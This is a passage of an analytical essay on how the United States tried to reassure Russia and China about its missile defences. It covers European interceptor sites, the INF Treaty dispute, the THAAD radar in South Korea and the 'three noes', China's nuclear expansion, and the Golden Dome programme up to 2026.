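At their Chicago summit in May 2012, NATO leaders declared that their missile defence was not directed against Russia and would "not undermine Russia's strategic deterrence capabilities" (Barzashka, 2013, *Obama's missile defence flexibility*). Washington offered to put similar words into a politically binding statement of its own, but Moscow continued to ask for a legally binding one. Although the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had shown that legal promises can end too, it had also given Russia a reason to distrust anything weaker.

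Barzashka wrote that nobody believed the existing NATO system threatened Russia, and that the dispute was about whether future defences could threaten future Russian forces. NATO kept offering evidence about the existing system. Late in 2013, Alexander Vershbow, the alliance's deputy secretary general, was still appealing to "facts and physics" in *NATO Missile Defense Is No Threat to Russia* (Vershbow, 2013), and noted that respected Russian generals and scientists agreed with him. He was right about the physics of the planned system, but he could not say what NATO would build in the 2020s.

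### Cancelling the part that Russia disliked most

On 15 March 2013 the United States cancelled the fourth phase of its European missile defence plan, which would have put the fastest SM-3 interceptor in Poland. Russia had objected to this phase more than to any other, so its reaction to the cancellation is some evidence of what had concerned it.

Within days, Ryabkov told the newspaper Kommersant, "This is not a concession to Russia," according to TASS's *RF sees no grounds to change stance on missile defense*. He said that Russia's objections stood because the remaining interceptors would be on ships that could move from one sea to another within several days. That estimate was realistic, since a destroyer making 20 knots covers about 890 kilometres a day and could get from the American base at Rota, in southern Spain, to the North Sea in roughly three days.

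Ryabkov also pointed out that Washington had announced on the same day that it would add 14 ground-based interceptors in Alaska, an increase of almost half. Sokov and Pomper note that a simulation the Russian defence ministry showed in 2012 had included interceptors in Alaska and California as well as those in Europe. The announcement could therefore look to Moscow like a relocation of American defences.

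Some Russians outside the government were more positive. Interfax's *US missile defence rethink removes main irritant for Moscow* (2013) reported Viktor Yesin as saying that the "main irritant" was gone and a compromise was now possible. He still wanted the negotiators to deal with the site in Poland, near Russia's Kaliningrad region. Rogov saw a "window of opportunity" for serious talks. But Igor Korotchenko, a defence analyst close to the defence ministry, thought American aims had not changed at all. Interfax's *Changes in U.S. plans for Europe-based missile defense system* (2013) reported that the ministry itself wanted talks on exactly what Washington was cancelling.

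The cancellation was also a weaker signal because the United States officially attributed it to development problems and a lack of money. An expansive builder, in the terms of the Bayesian example, would also have cancelled a troubled interceptor, so Russia had little reason to think it more likely that the United States was a limited builder. According to the Institute of Modern Russia, a research group critical of the Kremlin, some Russian officials expected the fourth phase to return once the money and technology were available.

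Obama had little room to present the decision differently, because Republicans in Congress were watching for concessions to Russia. Sokov and Pomper suggest that he may have avoided consulting Moscow beforehand so that nobody could accuse him of selling out allies. To reassure a rival, a president may need to claim credit for a concession that is often safer to deny at home.

Within a month Obama went further and offered Putin a legally binding agreement to exchange information showing that neither side's programmes threatened the other's deterrent, according to *Obama proposes exchanging info on missile defense in letter to Putin* (2013), an Interfax report citing Kommersant. The agreement would have been legally binding, as Moscow wanted, but it would have required transparency instead of limits on missile defence. The two governments never concluded such an agreement, and Russia's annexation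 of Crimea in 2014 ended most of its cooperation with NATO.

The cancellation therefore cannot settle whether the Russian fear was real. Russia would have pointed to the ships and to Alaska, as Ryabkov did, whether it was worried about expansion or wanted to keep a useful grievance. Sokov and Pomper take a middle view, and think that Russian experts, in and out of government, knew American defences would not threaten their deterrent for about ten years, if ever, and that official statements often exaggerated the urgency for public effect.

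### What was in the launch tubes

Apart from its concerns about interception, Russia argued that the European sites broke the INF Treaty because they put the Mk 41 launcher on land. The treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, banned ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. The sites in Romania and Poland, known as Aegis Ashore, use the Mk 41 to fire SM-3 interceptors. On warships the same launcher also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can hit targets well over a thousand kilometres away.

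Russia charged in 2014 that Aegis Ashore violated the INF Treaty, soon after Washington had accused Russia of violating the same treaty with a cruise missile. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave no public answer at first, and it was unclear whether it meant to modify the launcher. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, later gave a technical assurance. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* quotes him as saying that the land system might look like the one on a ship but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. The United States had never tested the land system with a Tomahawk.

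This kind of assurance was weak because satellites cannot observe software and its owner can change it. An interceptor's speed, by contrast, depends on its size and fuel, which an outsider can observe. In August 2019, days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from an Mk 41 launcher on land in California. The Pentagon said that the test equipment differed from Aegis Ashore. The test showed that the launcher could be turned into a land-based cruise missile system, though it did not refute McKeon's statement.

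There were also good reasons to doubt that the United States would load Tomahawks at the sites in Romania or Poland. Each site has 24 tubes, so the two together could hold at most 48 Tomahawks, and only by giving up every interceptor. One American destroyer has about twice as many tubes as both sites combined and is much harder to find. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner and would take one and a half to two hours to reach Moscow, so it would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack on the Russian leadership. Still, the launchers gave Moscow a useful countercharge when it was accused of violating the treaty, and in February 2019 it demanded that Washington destroy those in Romania, RFE/RL reported.

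Inspectors could at least determine what was in the launch tubes. In *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*, Putin (2020) proposed that Russian inspectors visit Aegis Ashore and that NATO inspectors confirm that the disputed Russian missile, the 9M729, was absent from military sites in Kaliningrad. The American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, called the proposal "a non-starter", according to Reif and Bugos (2020) in *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles*. France, Germany and Britain neither accepted nor rejected it.

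The United States had a reasonable objection to the exchange. It believed that Russia already had about 100 of these missiles within range of NATO countries. The War Zone's *Putin Says He'll Limit Cruise Missile Deployments* pointed out that Russia could clear Kaliningrad before an inspection and refill it quickly afterwards, because the launchers travel by road and can be moved by air, whereas the Aegis Ashore sites were fixed. The same article claims that Russia had turned down earlier American offers to inspect those sites, which suggests that each government preferred inspections when it had proposed them.

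By January 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, Washington had changed its position. In a written reply to Russian security demands, it said it was prepared to discuss ways to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the Romanian and Polish sites. In return, Russia would have to allow similar checks at two missile bases in Russia chosen by the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*. Choosing the bases would have reduced the risk that Russia showed inspectors an empty site. Washington also said it would consult Romania and Poland, which it had not done with the Polish and Czech hosts before its earlier inspection offer. The Spanish newspaper El País published the leaked reply on 2 February, and the Pentagon confirmed that it was genuine, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *The U.S. and NATO Deliver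 Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022).

Russia replied on 17 February, a week before it invaded Ukraine. In its *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry said it was "possible to consider" the American version of what it described as a Russian idea. But the ministry insisted that its demands were a package, the main ones being an end to NATO's enlargement and the withdrawal of American forces from central and eastern Europe. It argued that arms control measures would not last without a broader settlement.

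Russia had asked for these inspections fifteen months earlier but set them aside when the United States offered to discuss them. The launchers may still have worried Russian planners, but they evidently mattered much less to the Kremlin than Ukraine and NATO did. An assurance can address a complaint well and still have almost no effect when the complaint was never the main source of conflict.

### The radar at Seongju

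The dispute over Korea concerned a single THAAD battery. The United States and South Korea announced talks on it in February 2016 and decided in July to deploy it at Seongju, in the country's south-east. South Korea wanted protection from North Korean missiles. The State Department said that THAAD would not affect China's deterrent, and repeated this in June after Xi Jinping raised his objections in person with South Korea's prime minister, according to The Korea Times' *US rejects China's concern about THAAD*.

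China objected mainly to the battery's radar, the AN/TPY-2, which has two modes. In terminal mode, it guides THAAD's own interceptors towards descending missiles. In forward-based mode, it detects missiles soon after launch and sends tracking data to other defences. Washington said that the radar in Korea would stay in terminal mode, but both modes use the same hardware, and a crew could convert the radar to forward-based mode within hours.

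South Korean officials put the radar's range at 600 to 800 kilometres in terminal mode, while Chinese commentators often put it at 2,000 kilometres or more in forward-based mode. Part of the difference came from the target, because a radar detects a large rocket body from much further away than a small warhead. An object must reflect sixteen times as much energy to be detected at twice the distance.

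From Seongju, a radar range of 600 kilometres covers most of North Korea and barely reaches the Chinese coast. A range of 2,000 kilometres extends far past Beijing, which is about 1,100 kilometres away. But because the Earth is curved, a missile 2,000 kilometres away would have to climb to roughly 300 kilometres before the radar could detect it, so even in its longer-range mode the radar could not observe launches deep inside China.

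China feared that the radar, if it faced China, would detect intercontinental missiles earlier than American radars in Alaska and Guam could. Holmes (2017), in *U.S. deployment of missile system in South Korea riles China*, explains that this might give American defences more time to react. Theodore Postol told her programme, the PBS NewsHour, that from a technical point of view the United States seemed to be seeking an advantage over China's deterrent. Lindsey Ford, a former Pentagon official, replied that the concern would matter only if the two countries were already heading into a nuclear war. The same is true of every concern about second-strike capability, and it does not make China's concern unreasonable.

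Swaine reports that Li Bin, a nuclear weapons specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the radar could gather new data on the trajectories and warheads of Chinese missiles, which would do some harm to China's deterrent. But Li thought the overall effect would be "very limited". China reportedly kept most of its intercontinental missiles outside the north-east and most of its missile submarines in the South China Sea, where the radar could not follow them. The United States also already had two radars of the same type in Japan, so a third would add less.

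Li and Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar then at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that South Korea use a shorter-range radar, such as Israel's Green Pine, which could still have provided effective protection. This would have been far more reassuring than a promise about which mode a radar would operate in, because a crew cannot quickly convert a small radar into a large one. Li also urged Beijing to accept the American briefing it had turned down in March. Few Chinese commentators agreed with him, and one military source said informed people could easily see through the technical "excuses".

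Zhao (2018), in *The Perception Gap in the THAAD Dispute*, drew on discussions with officials and experts to describe how each side thought the other was pretending. Americans commonly believed that China knew THAAD was harmless and was using the issue to pursue other aims, so there was no point in accommodating it. They had reached a very similar conclusion about Russia in 2007, and in both cases it gave them a reason to stop trying to reassure the other country. Chinese experts believed that South Korea knew THAAD could not protect it and had given in to American pressure. South Koreans denied this, and most of their experts thought the system useful. Zhao thought that THAAD could protect large areas of central and southern South Korea, though not Seoul, which is too close to the border.

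Swaine considers the Chinese technical argument logical but fairly weak, and he thinks resentment and suspicion of American policy were deeper causes of China's objection. Many Chinese saw Seoul's decision as a betrayal by a friendly neighbour that had joined an American effort to contain China. If he is right, a briefing on the radar could have removed only a small part of the objection.

### Retaliation and the "three noes"

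China retaliated against South Korea rather than the United States. After the July 2016 decision to deploy the battery, it suspended a high-level defence dialogue and postponed a visit by South Korea's defence minister, and its tourism authority reportedly ordered a 20 per cent cut in the number of Chinese tourists visiting the country. The pressure grew as the battery arrived in 2017. Government-backed boycotts helped cut Hyundai's and Kia's sales by 47 per cent in the first half of that year, according to CSDS (2023), a research centre in Brussels. *South Korea's Strategic Approach to China* (2018) describes the sanctions as narrowly focused.

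The retaliation did not stop the deployment. In May 2017 South Koreans elected a new president, Moon Jae-in, whose party had opposed THAAD, but the deployment was complete by September. At the end of October China and South Korea agreed to restore normal relations, and South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, gave what became known as the "three noes". The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *China & South Korea End THAAD Dispute* (2017) lists them as no further THAAD batteries, no part in an American regional missile defence, and no military alliance with the United States and Japan.

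| Assurance | Fear that it addressed | Could China check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No more THAAD batteries | Expansion of the system | Easily, since launchers and radars are visible |
| No part in a regional American defence | Radar data helping to defend the United States | Hardly, since data links are hard to see |
| No three-way alliance | South Korea helping to contain China | Partly, since a treaty would be public but quiet cooperation might not be |

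These assurances did not change the Seongju radar's location, two modes or range, but the sanctions gradually subsided over the following months. The American briefings had covered the battery's technical limits. Seoul's assurances were about what it would do next and whose side it would be on, which was closer to what Chinese officials had objected to all along.

The political limits probably did more than the technical offers to ease the dispute, but the evidence is mostly timing, and other things changed in 2017. Moon's election gave Beijing a more sympathetic government in Seoul. Once the battery was fully in place, sanctions could no longer prevent it, and other countries had already seen what a similar decision might bring. Beijing may have wanted a way to end the quarrel without admitting failure, and the three noes provided one. China also never took the briefing, so its response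 to the technical case cannot be compared with its response to Kang's assurances.

The assurances were also weaker than the name "three noes" implies. According to Asia Times, Kang told parliament that "we are not considering any additional THAAD deployments", which describes current plans and does not rule out later deployments. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Controversy Over "Three Noes" on THAAD and National Interest* argues that the three noes were never a deal and that Seoul had only restated existing policy, since it had long preferred to develop its own missile defences and was not considering an alliance with Japan.

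If Seoul gave up nothing by stating the three noes, they gave China almost no evidence of Seoul's intentions. Seoul may have given up something, though, because people in Washington worried that Moon was drifting away from the alliance, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI, 2019). A government that annoys its main protector to calm a neighbour gives the neighbour some evidence of its intentions.

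The vagueness that made the settlement possible also caused trouble later. In October 2020, after South Korea denied that the three noes were an agreement, China replied that the two sides had agreed at the time to handle the matter in stages, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial*. The dispute worsened in 2022 under a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, who had talked during his campaign about buying more THAAD batteries. In July the Chinese foreign ministry publicly demanded that Seoul keep to the three noes. Seoul replied that protecting its people from North Korea was a matter of "security sovereignty", according to Asia Business Daily. In August Beijing claimed that Moon's government had also promised to restrict the use of the existing battery. Yoon's government treated the three noes and the alleged restriction as its predecessor's policy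 and denied that it was bound by either.

This quarrel illustrates the commitment problem. A political assurance that eased a dispute in 2017 was in doubt within five years because a different party had won an election. The quarrel also shows that Beijing valued the three noes, since it demanded that Seoul keep to them. The dispute did not return to its earlier level, as Yoon's government added no battery and China did not repeat the boycotts of 2017. The three noes seem to have brought several years of calmer relations, but there is little sign that they made China think THAAD less threatening.

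### Quieter cases

The European and Korean disputes are well documented because they were bitter, which makes them a poor guide to how often assurances work. Suppose the United States had briefed rivals about ten deployments and eight of the briefings had satisfied them. The two failures would have produced nearly all the speeches, sanctions and scholarly articles, so anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that briefings always fail.

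China objected far less strongly to the American radars in Japan than to the one in Korea, although they are the same type and the United States openly used those in Japan in forward-based mode. Japan's distance from China and its long-standing alliance with the United States may explain the difference, or China may have thought it had less chance of changing Japan's mind. The contrast makes it less likely that the radar's technical capability alone determined how strongly China protested.

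The two disputes are also similar in ways that limit what comparing them can establish. In each, the United States was building on a smaller ally's land, and the rival could hope to win by pressuring that ally. Russia and China might have responded differently to a defence on American soil, where there was no host country to pressure, or to a builder that had not recently left a treaty limiting its defences.

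Neither history can show what would have happened without the assurances. Russia might have refused to sign New START, or built more missiles, if American officials had not spent years explaining the interceptors' limits. Russian and Chinese leaders may also have been less worried in private than they appeared in public. The Soviet papers on Star Wars revealed private doubts about the threat, but comparable papers on Aegis Ashore and THAAD are still secret.

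## Statements and forces: what Russia and China say they fear and what they build

Outsiders lack access to Russian and Chinese planning papers, so they have to rely on what specialists in the two countries publish or tell interviewers, and on the weapons the two governments build.

Zhao (2020), in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, used Chinese and English sources to work out why the United States and China saw American missile defence so differently. He thinks that China's leaders, officers and civilian experts are genuinely worried. But he found that they rarely explain exactly what worries them, and that American capabilities and policy, and China's response to them, are also ambiguous.

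### An unclear complaint and an unclear promise

China's complaint is unclear because it combines many worries without ranking them. Chinese writers object that American defences could stop Chinese retaliation against the United States, make China's conventional missiles less effective in a regional war, monitor Chinese aircraft and strengthen America's alliances in Asia. Zhao argues that the ranking matters because changing how or where a system operates might settle a specific military worry, whereas a worry about alliances needs political reassurance.

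Chinese experts also focus on one kind of war, in which the United States launches an all-out first strike and China fires back everything it has left. Zhao thinks a nuclear exchange is more likely to start in the region, perhaps during a conventional war over Taiwan or the islands near Japan, and that either side might want to keep it limited. Suppose Washington used a few nuclear weapons and Beijing wanted to reply with five warheads aimed at the United States. If each of 44 ground-based interceptors works nine times in ten and the defence fires two at each warhead, it has about a 95 per cent chance of stopping all five, however many missiles China still has at home. China would have to fire more than 22 warheads to exhaust the interceptors, which is too many for a limited reply. An assurance that the defence cannot stop China's whole arsenal therefore does not address a limited exchange.

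Washington has not explained how China should tell a defence against North Korea from one that could stop Chinese missiles. Chinese experts also cannot tell whether Washington kept its homeland defence small because its aims were limited or because a larger system would cost too much and might not work. Years of American restraint therefore gave Beijing little evidence of Washington's intentions.

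Even cancelling a programme may do little to reduce rivals' fears. Zhao's *Calculus on Missile Defense and Hypersonic Glide* (2017) lists the multiple kill vehicle, a plan to put several small interceptors on one rocket, among the possible breakthroughs that worried Russia and China. It cites two Russian specialists who noted that Chinese writers keep discussing American programmes after they end.

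China's response to American missile defence is unclear because weapons that could defeat it have many other uses. Some prominent Chinese experts favour attacking every weak point of the American system, including its satellites and communications. American planners could reasonably see weapons designed for such attacks as preparation for a much wider war. Zhao found little detailed discussion in China of how many countermeasures would be enough.

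He recommends that China adopt a consistent method for judging foreign threats, explain more openly how much retaliation it considers sufficient, and clarify what its shorter-range nuclear missiles are for. The United States should study whether it could make defences against North Korea easier to distinguish from those that affect China, and help Chinese specialists follow American debates. It should also consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This would address the first step in the sequence China fears, but China would have little reason to believe the promise unless American forces changed with it.

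Zhao also wants experts from the two countries to use public data to work through their technical disagreements and to assess North Korea's missiles together. Such joint work seems more promising than another briefing, because each side's experts could vouch for the results at home, as Velikhov's group of scientists may have done in Moscow.

In his 2017 article, Zhao argued that Russia's fears were probably as sincere as China's. Both countries assume that few of their weapons would survive an American first strike, and both distrust Washington enough to plan for the worst. Both border North Korea, so interceptors that can stop a North Korean missile could engage some Russian and Chinese missiles too. But China's case is fairly weak evidence about Russia, which has a far larger arsenal and so has much less to fear from the same interceptors.

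### A larger arsenal without more confidence

Wu Riqiang, a nuclear expert at Renmin University in Beijing, said in 2019 that American missile defence would be the biggest challenge to China's deterrent for the foreseeable future. His historical research makes that anxiety rather puzzling. According to Zhao, Wu concluded that Chinese leaders already thought they had an effective deterrent in the mid-1980s, when they had only a few liquid-fuelled missiles in silos. The leaders could not be sure that any would survive a first strike, but they believed an enemy's doubt about destroying them all was enough to deter an attack.

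The United States then had almost a hundred times as many nuclear weapons as China. By 2020 it had about twelve times as many, and China had roughly 116 missiles that could reach the American homeland. Yet Chinese experts sounded no less worried than before.

Changes in American war plans and weapons are part of the explanation. The United States had put China back into its nuclear war plans in 1992, ten years after taking it out. Its missiles had become more accurate, its sensors were better at finding targets, and its conventional weapons could now destroy some of those targets. Chinese experts remarked that the United States had once been able to wipe out China's nuclear forces a hundred times over and could still do it ten times over.

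China's own standards for nuclear retaliation had also risen. Some Chinese experts told the scholars Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel that China's criteria for how certain retaliation must be had changed. Xi has called the missile force a strategic underpinning of China's great-power status. Military planners had prepared hundreds of options for nuclear retaliation and had more money to spend.

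The same defence can look much more dangerous when leaders change their standard for an adequate deterrent. In the earlier example, in which 17 Chinese warheads survive and American interceptors work very well, there is about a one-in-six chance that at least one warhead gets through. Chinese leaders of the 1980s might have thought that this risk of losing a city would deter any American president. Leaders who want assured retaliation would be alarmed that the chance was so low. An American engineer could therefore prove every figure in a briefing and still fail to reassure them, because the disagreement is about how much certainty a deterrent needs.

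Chinese anxiety did not rise steadily, however. Two years after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, *China Debates Missile Defence* (Survival, 2004) found that many Chinese analysts had concluded that time was on China's side, a view supported by sober technical assessments of the prospects for missile defence. The Soviet leadership of 1987 had likewise become calmer once it believed it had time to respond. But Beijing had also decided to put stable relations with the United States and Japan ahead of its long-term concerns, so diplomacy may explain some of the restraint. Beijing still suspected that the defences were part of an effort to contain China.

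### Putin's answer to a defence he said he could beat

On 1 March 2018 Putin told Russia's parliament about a set of new nuclear weapons. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) describes his announcement as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One weapon, Avangard, is a warhead that glides and manoeuvres instead of following a predictable path. Another, a large missile called Sarmat, could approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding defences that face north. Putin also presented a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said that no existing or future defence could stop the cruise missile. Commanders of Russia's missile forces have made similar claims about their more conventional missiles.

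These boasts seem to contradict two decades of Russian complaints. If Russia can already defeat any defence, it has little reason to fear one. A government might sincerely hold both positions if it thought its weapons would work only because it kept spending on them, and its complaint would then be about the cost. Putin also had reasons to exaggerate. He wanted Washington to believe missile defence was futile, and he was speaking less than three weeks before a presidential election.

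The weapons are better evidence than the speech. A torpedo that takes many hours to cross an ocean is a poor substitute for a missile unless its owner worries about interceptors or wants a spectacular weapon to show off. Avangard descends from a gliding warhead that Soviet designers worked on in the 1980s, so the American withdrawal cannot have been the original reason for it. But the Soviet warhead was already meant partly to get past American defences.

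Russia's complaints about American defences did not fade after 2018, as they should have if the new weapons had settled its worries. Russia may have doubted the weapons, expected American defences to improve, or found the complaints useful in themselves.

### Why China is building

China's arsenal has grown much faster than Russia's in the 2020s. Chin and Mandhana (2026), in *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia*, a Wall Street Journal article, put China's arsenal at around 600 warheads, up from the low 200s at the start of the decade. Zhao's figure for 2020 was about 320, so the arsenal has either almost doubled or nearly tripled, depending on which starting figure is used. Chin and Mandhana also reported that a uranium enrichment plant in Sichuan was nearing completion. Some American researchers think it will probably produce material for weapons, which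 China had not made for four decades.

A rough calculation shows how much of this growth American defences could explain. The 44 ground-based interceptors can stop at most about 22 warheads if the defence fires two at each. To replace those 22 in a retaliatory strike, China has to add enough warheads for 22 more to survive an American attack. That means 220 more if it expects a tenth to survive, or about 73 if it expects three-tenths to. China has added roughly 280 warheads since 2020 by Zhao's starting figure, and perhaps 400 by the Journal's. The present American defence could therefore account for more than half of the expansion at the lower survival rate, and at most about a quarter at the higher. The calculation assumes every Chinese warhead can reach the United States, which overstates China's ability to retaliate.

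The timing of China's rapid expansion is less consistent with a response to existing US defences. The expansion began between 2017 and October 2022, and the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors at both dates. It also came nearly two decades after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Beijing may instead have been reacting to the defences it expected. Lamb and Grego cite a RAND Corporation study for the point that rivals respond to what they think a defence could do in future as well as what it can do now. McNamara's planners did this in the 1960s. But the United States is always likely to improve its defences eventually, so this explanation could fit a Chinese build-up in almost any year. Supporting it requires evidence of what Chinese planners expected around 2020 and why their expectations changed.

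The other explanations also fit part of the record. Great-power status could explain the size of the new force but not when the buildup began, because China's leaders have linked nuclear weapons to status for decades. More flexible war plans would require more warheads, including some for regional targets. Fear of accurate American missiles would be a reason to build new silos, since an attacker has to use weapons on each one. By 2018, relations with Washington were also worse than at any time since the early 1970s, according to research by Yan Xuetong's team at Tsinghua University. A deterrent that seemed sufficient when relations were friendly might no longer seem so. The published evidence is not enough to answer Zhao's question of how much of China's anxiety would remain if the United States could completely remove its concerns about missile defence.

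Some American analysts think nearly all of it would remain. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia and China. He notes that the United States did not modernise its strategic nuclear forces for decades, while the other two built extensively. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) goes further, arguing that the United States has never been the lead cause of an arms race. In some Cold War cases, it says, the Soviet Union acted after the United States had not, or did not act after the United States had. If Moscow and Beijing build for their own reasons, a promise to leave their deterrents alone gains nothing and leaves Americans exposed.

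The record since 2017 gives this view some support. Washington kept its homeland interceptors at 44, and China expanded its forces anyway. Russia and China have also worked on their own strategic defences, although they describe American ones as destabilising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Dynamics In A Multipolar Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense World* found that each of the four countries developing such defences seemed to want at least limited protection, and that each would respond to the others' defences with countermeasures.

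But American restraint was only partial, since the United States was improving the SM-3 and its sensors over the same years. Beijing also had reason to doubt that the restraint was voluntary. Even if missile defence is not the main cause of an arms race, it could still make one worse, and the institute accepts that American and Soviet programmes affected one another. American planners overreacted to weak Soviet defences in the 1960s, and there is no obvious reason why Chinese planners would avoid the same mistake.

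A negotiated bargain would test the argument more directly. Wu has proposed that the United States limit its defences to what it needs against North Korea, while China promises not to expand its arsenal. If China is building for reasons unrelated to US defences, it would presumably refuse. But the terms would be difficult to accept even if China wanted only a secure deterrent. If North Korea had 20 long-range missiles and Washington insisted on four interceptors for each, the United States would have 80 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of 40 Chinese warheads. If a tenth of a Chinese arsenal of 320 warheads survived a first strike, China would have 32 left, and on average fewer than one would get through. If three-tenths survived, about 56 would get through.

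Wu's bargain would therefore work better if China first made its existing missiles harder to destroy, for example by moving more of them onto submarines or mobile launchers. It would also need a rule for what happens when North Korea builds more missiles, since Washington would then want a higher limit.

### Golden Dome without the old assurance

For years Washington had told Russia and China that its homeland defence was meant for other countries. The National Institute for Public Policy explains that Washington made an exception for North Korea because it thought the country's leaders were more likely to behave irrationally and therefore harder to deter. Washington kept this position in its 2019 review, as The Diplomat's *Trump's Missile Defense Review Will Be Read Closely in China* (2019) noted, and in its 2022 review, which the Atlantic Council's *First We Will Defend the Homeland* (2025)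 quotes.

Support for the position was already weakening in Washington. In RUSI's *The US Must Upgrade its Missile Defence to Deter Russia and China*, two members of the bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission recalled its recommendation that the United States build defences able to defeat "coercive attacks" by Russia and China, by which they meant strikes intended to make Washington abandon its allies. Such defences could be much smaller than those needed against a full arsenal, but they would still be aimed at Russia and China.

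In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a defence against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The order also called for better ways to destroy missiles before launch. Both parts reinforced the old fear that Washington would attack first and then intercept any missiles that survived. The timing is useful for comparing assurances because the declared purpose changed years before the hardware could.

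Within months, on 8 May 2025, Russia and China issued a joint statement that described the plan as deeply destabilising. On 20 May Trump presented a design estimated to cost $175 billion. The next day, as TRT World reported, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the plan had "clear offensive implications" and urged Washington to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it "a sovereign matter for the United States". He said there were no details yet and denied that Russia was assessing a threat to nuclear parity.

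New technical information seems unlikely to have changed Russia's view between 8 and 21 May. The Kremlin was trying to improve relations with Trump at the time, which may explain Peskov's tone. In January 2026 Medvedev, now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Golden Dome "highly provocative", according to Fox News. He said it contradicted the link between offensive and defensive weapons that both countries had accepted in New START. Three days earlier the Pentagon had said in a new strategy that the shield would defeat "large missile barrages". But Medvedev often takes a harsher line than the Kremlin, so his remark alone does not show that Russian policy had hardened.

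Xi and Putin returned to the subject in a joint statement in Beijing on 20 May 2026. They said that Golden Dome "poses an obvious threat to strategic stability", according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. Using the US government's own wording, they pointed specifically to the aim of destroying the missiles of "peer adversaries", including before launch.

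About a week earlier, the US Congressional Budget Office had published what amounted to a technical assurance. It estimated that a defence able to carry out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years and include several thousand satellites. It also judged that Russia or China could overwhelm the system and that some of their missiles would hit their targets, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Русия и Китай критикуват САЩ заради "Златния купол" на Тръмп*, which drew on The New York Times. The office had no reason to flatter Moscow or Beijing, which should have made its judgement more credible than a Pentagon briefing. But the finding concerned an attack by a large arsenal, while the joint statement was partly about pre-emptive strikes, which would leave either country with a much smaller one.

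The estimate also described a different system from the one the Pentagon had in mind. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, had put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, which is less than a third of the estimate's annual cost. Because the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on its design, critics at home and rivals abroad were left to judge the programme by the president's most ambitious description of it.

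### A shield that passes over everyone

Space-based interceptors make the purpose of Golden Dome especially hard to judge from outside. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates how many Golden Dome would need, using a method Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller developed in 1990. An interceptor in low orbit is out of range of any given launch site nearly all the time, so a defence needs many in orbit for each one within reach of a launch.

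An interceptor that travels at 6 kilometres per second and has 150 seconds to reach a missile before the missile's engines stop can cover 900 kilometres. If orbiting interceptors are spread evenly around the Earth, about one in 230 will be close enough at any moment, so having ten within reach takes about 2,300. If the missile burns out sooner and leaves only 75 seconds, each interceptor covers half the distance and a quarter of the area, and the defence needs more than 9,000. Lair and colleagues estimate that a defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and conclude that Russia and China could easily adopt effective countermeasures.

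An American official could not use geography to reassure Beijing about a constellation of interceptors built against North Korea, because the satellites would also pass over China. Interceptors at Redzikowo could not reach the Vypolzovo missile because they were in the wrong place, but satellites do not stay in one place. China's silo fields lie at about the same latitude as North Korea, so a constellation that kept ten interceptors within reach of a North Korean launch site would keep roughly ten within reach of each Chinese field.

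The official could still offer a numerical assurance. If 60 Chinese missiles survived a first strike and were launched together from one field, at least 50 would get past ten orbiting interceptors. That assurance would hold only while the constellation stayed small, and a country able to launch thousands of satellites could probably launch thousands more.

In September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower aim, telling a conference in Ohio that the programme was giving priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", the Arms Control Association reported. The Pentagon would integrate existing systems by 2028, then add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

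Guetlein's statement restored only part of the old assurance. Defence against rogue states had always been the stated aim, but a decapitation attack (a surprise strike on American leaders) would most plausibly come from Russia or China. Trump's broader order remained in force, and work on space-based interceptors continued. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027.

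Moscow and Beijing may learn more from Congress's funding decisions than from the general's words. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve an extra $18 billion that Trump had requested for Golden Dome. A refusal would constrain the administration whether it intended to build an expansive system or a limited one, at least until a later Congress reversed the decision.

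### Capability, purpose or relations

The table compares reactions to American defences over four decades. It shows public reactions only, and other things changed between the cases.

| Case | State of the defence | Declared target | Relations with Washington | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and SDI, 1980s | Research | Soviet missiles | Good | Alarm, softened by good relations |
| China and American homeland defence, about 2004 | Not yet operational | Rogue states | Fairly stable | Muted opposition |
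| China and THAAD, 2016–17 | One regional battery | North Korea | Poor | Protests and sanctions |
| Russia and Golden Dome, May 2025 | Plans | Rogue states and peers | Moscow hoped for improvement | Hostile joint statement, mild Kremlin response |
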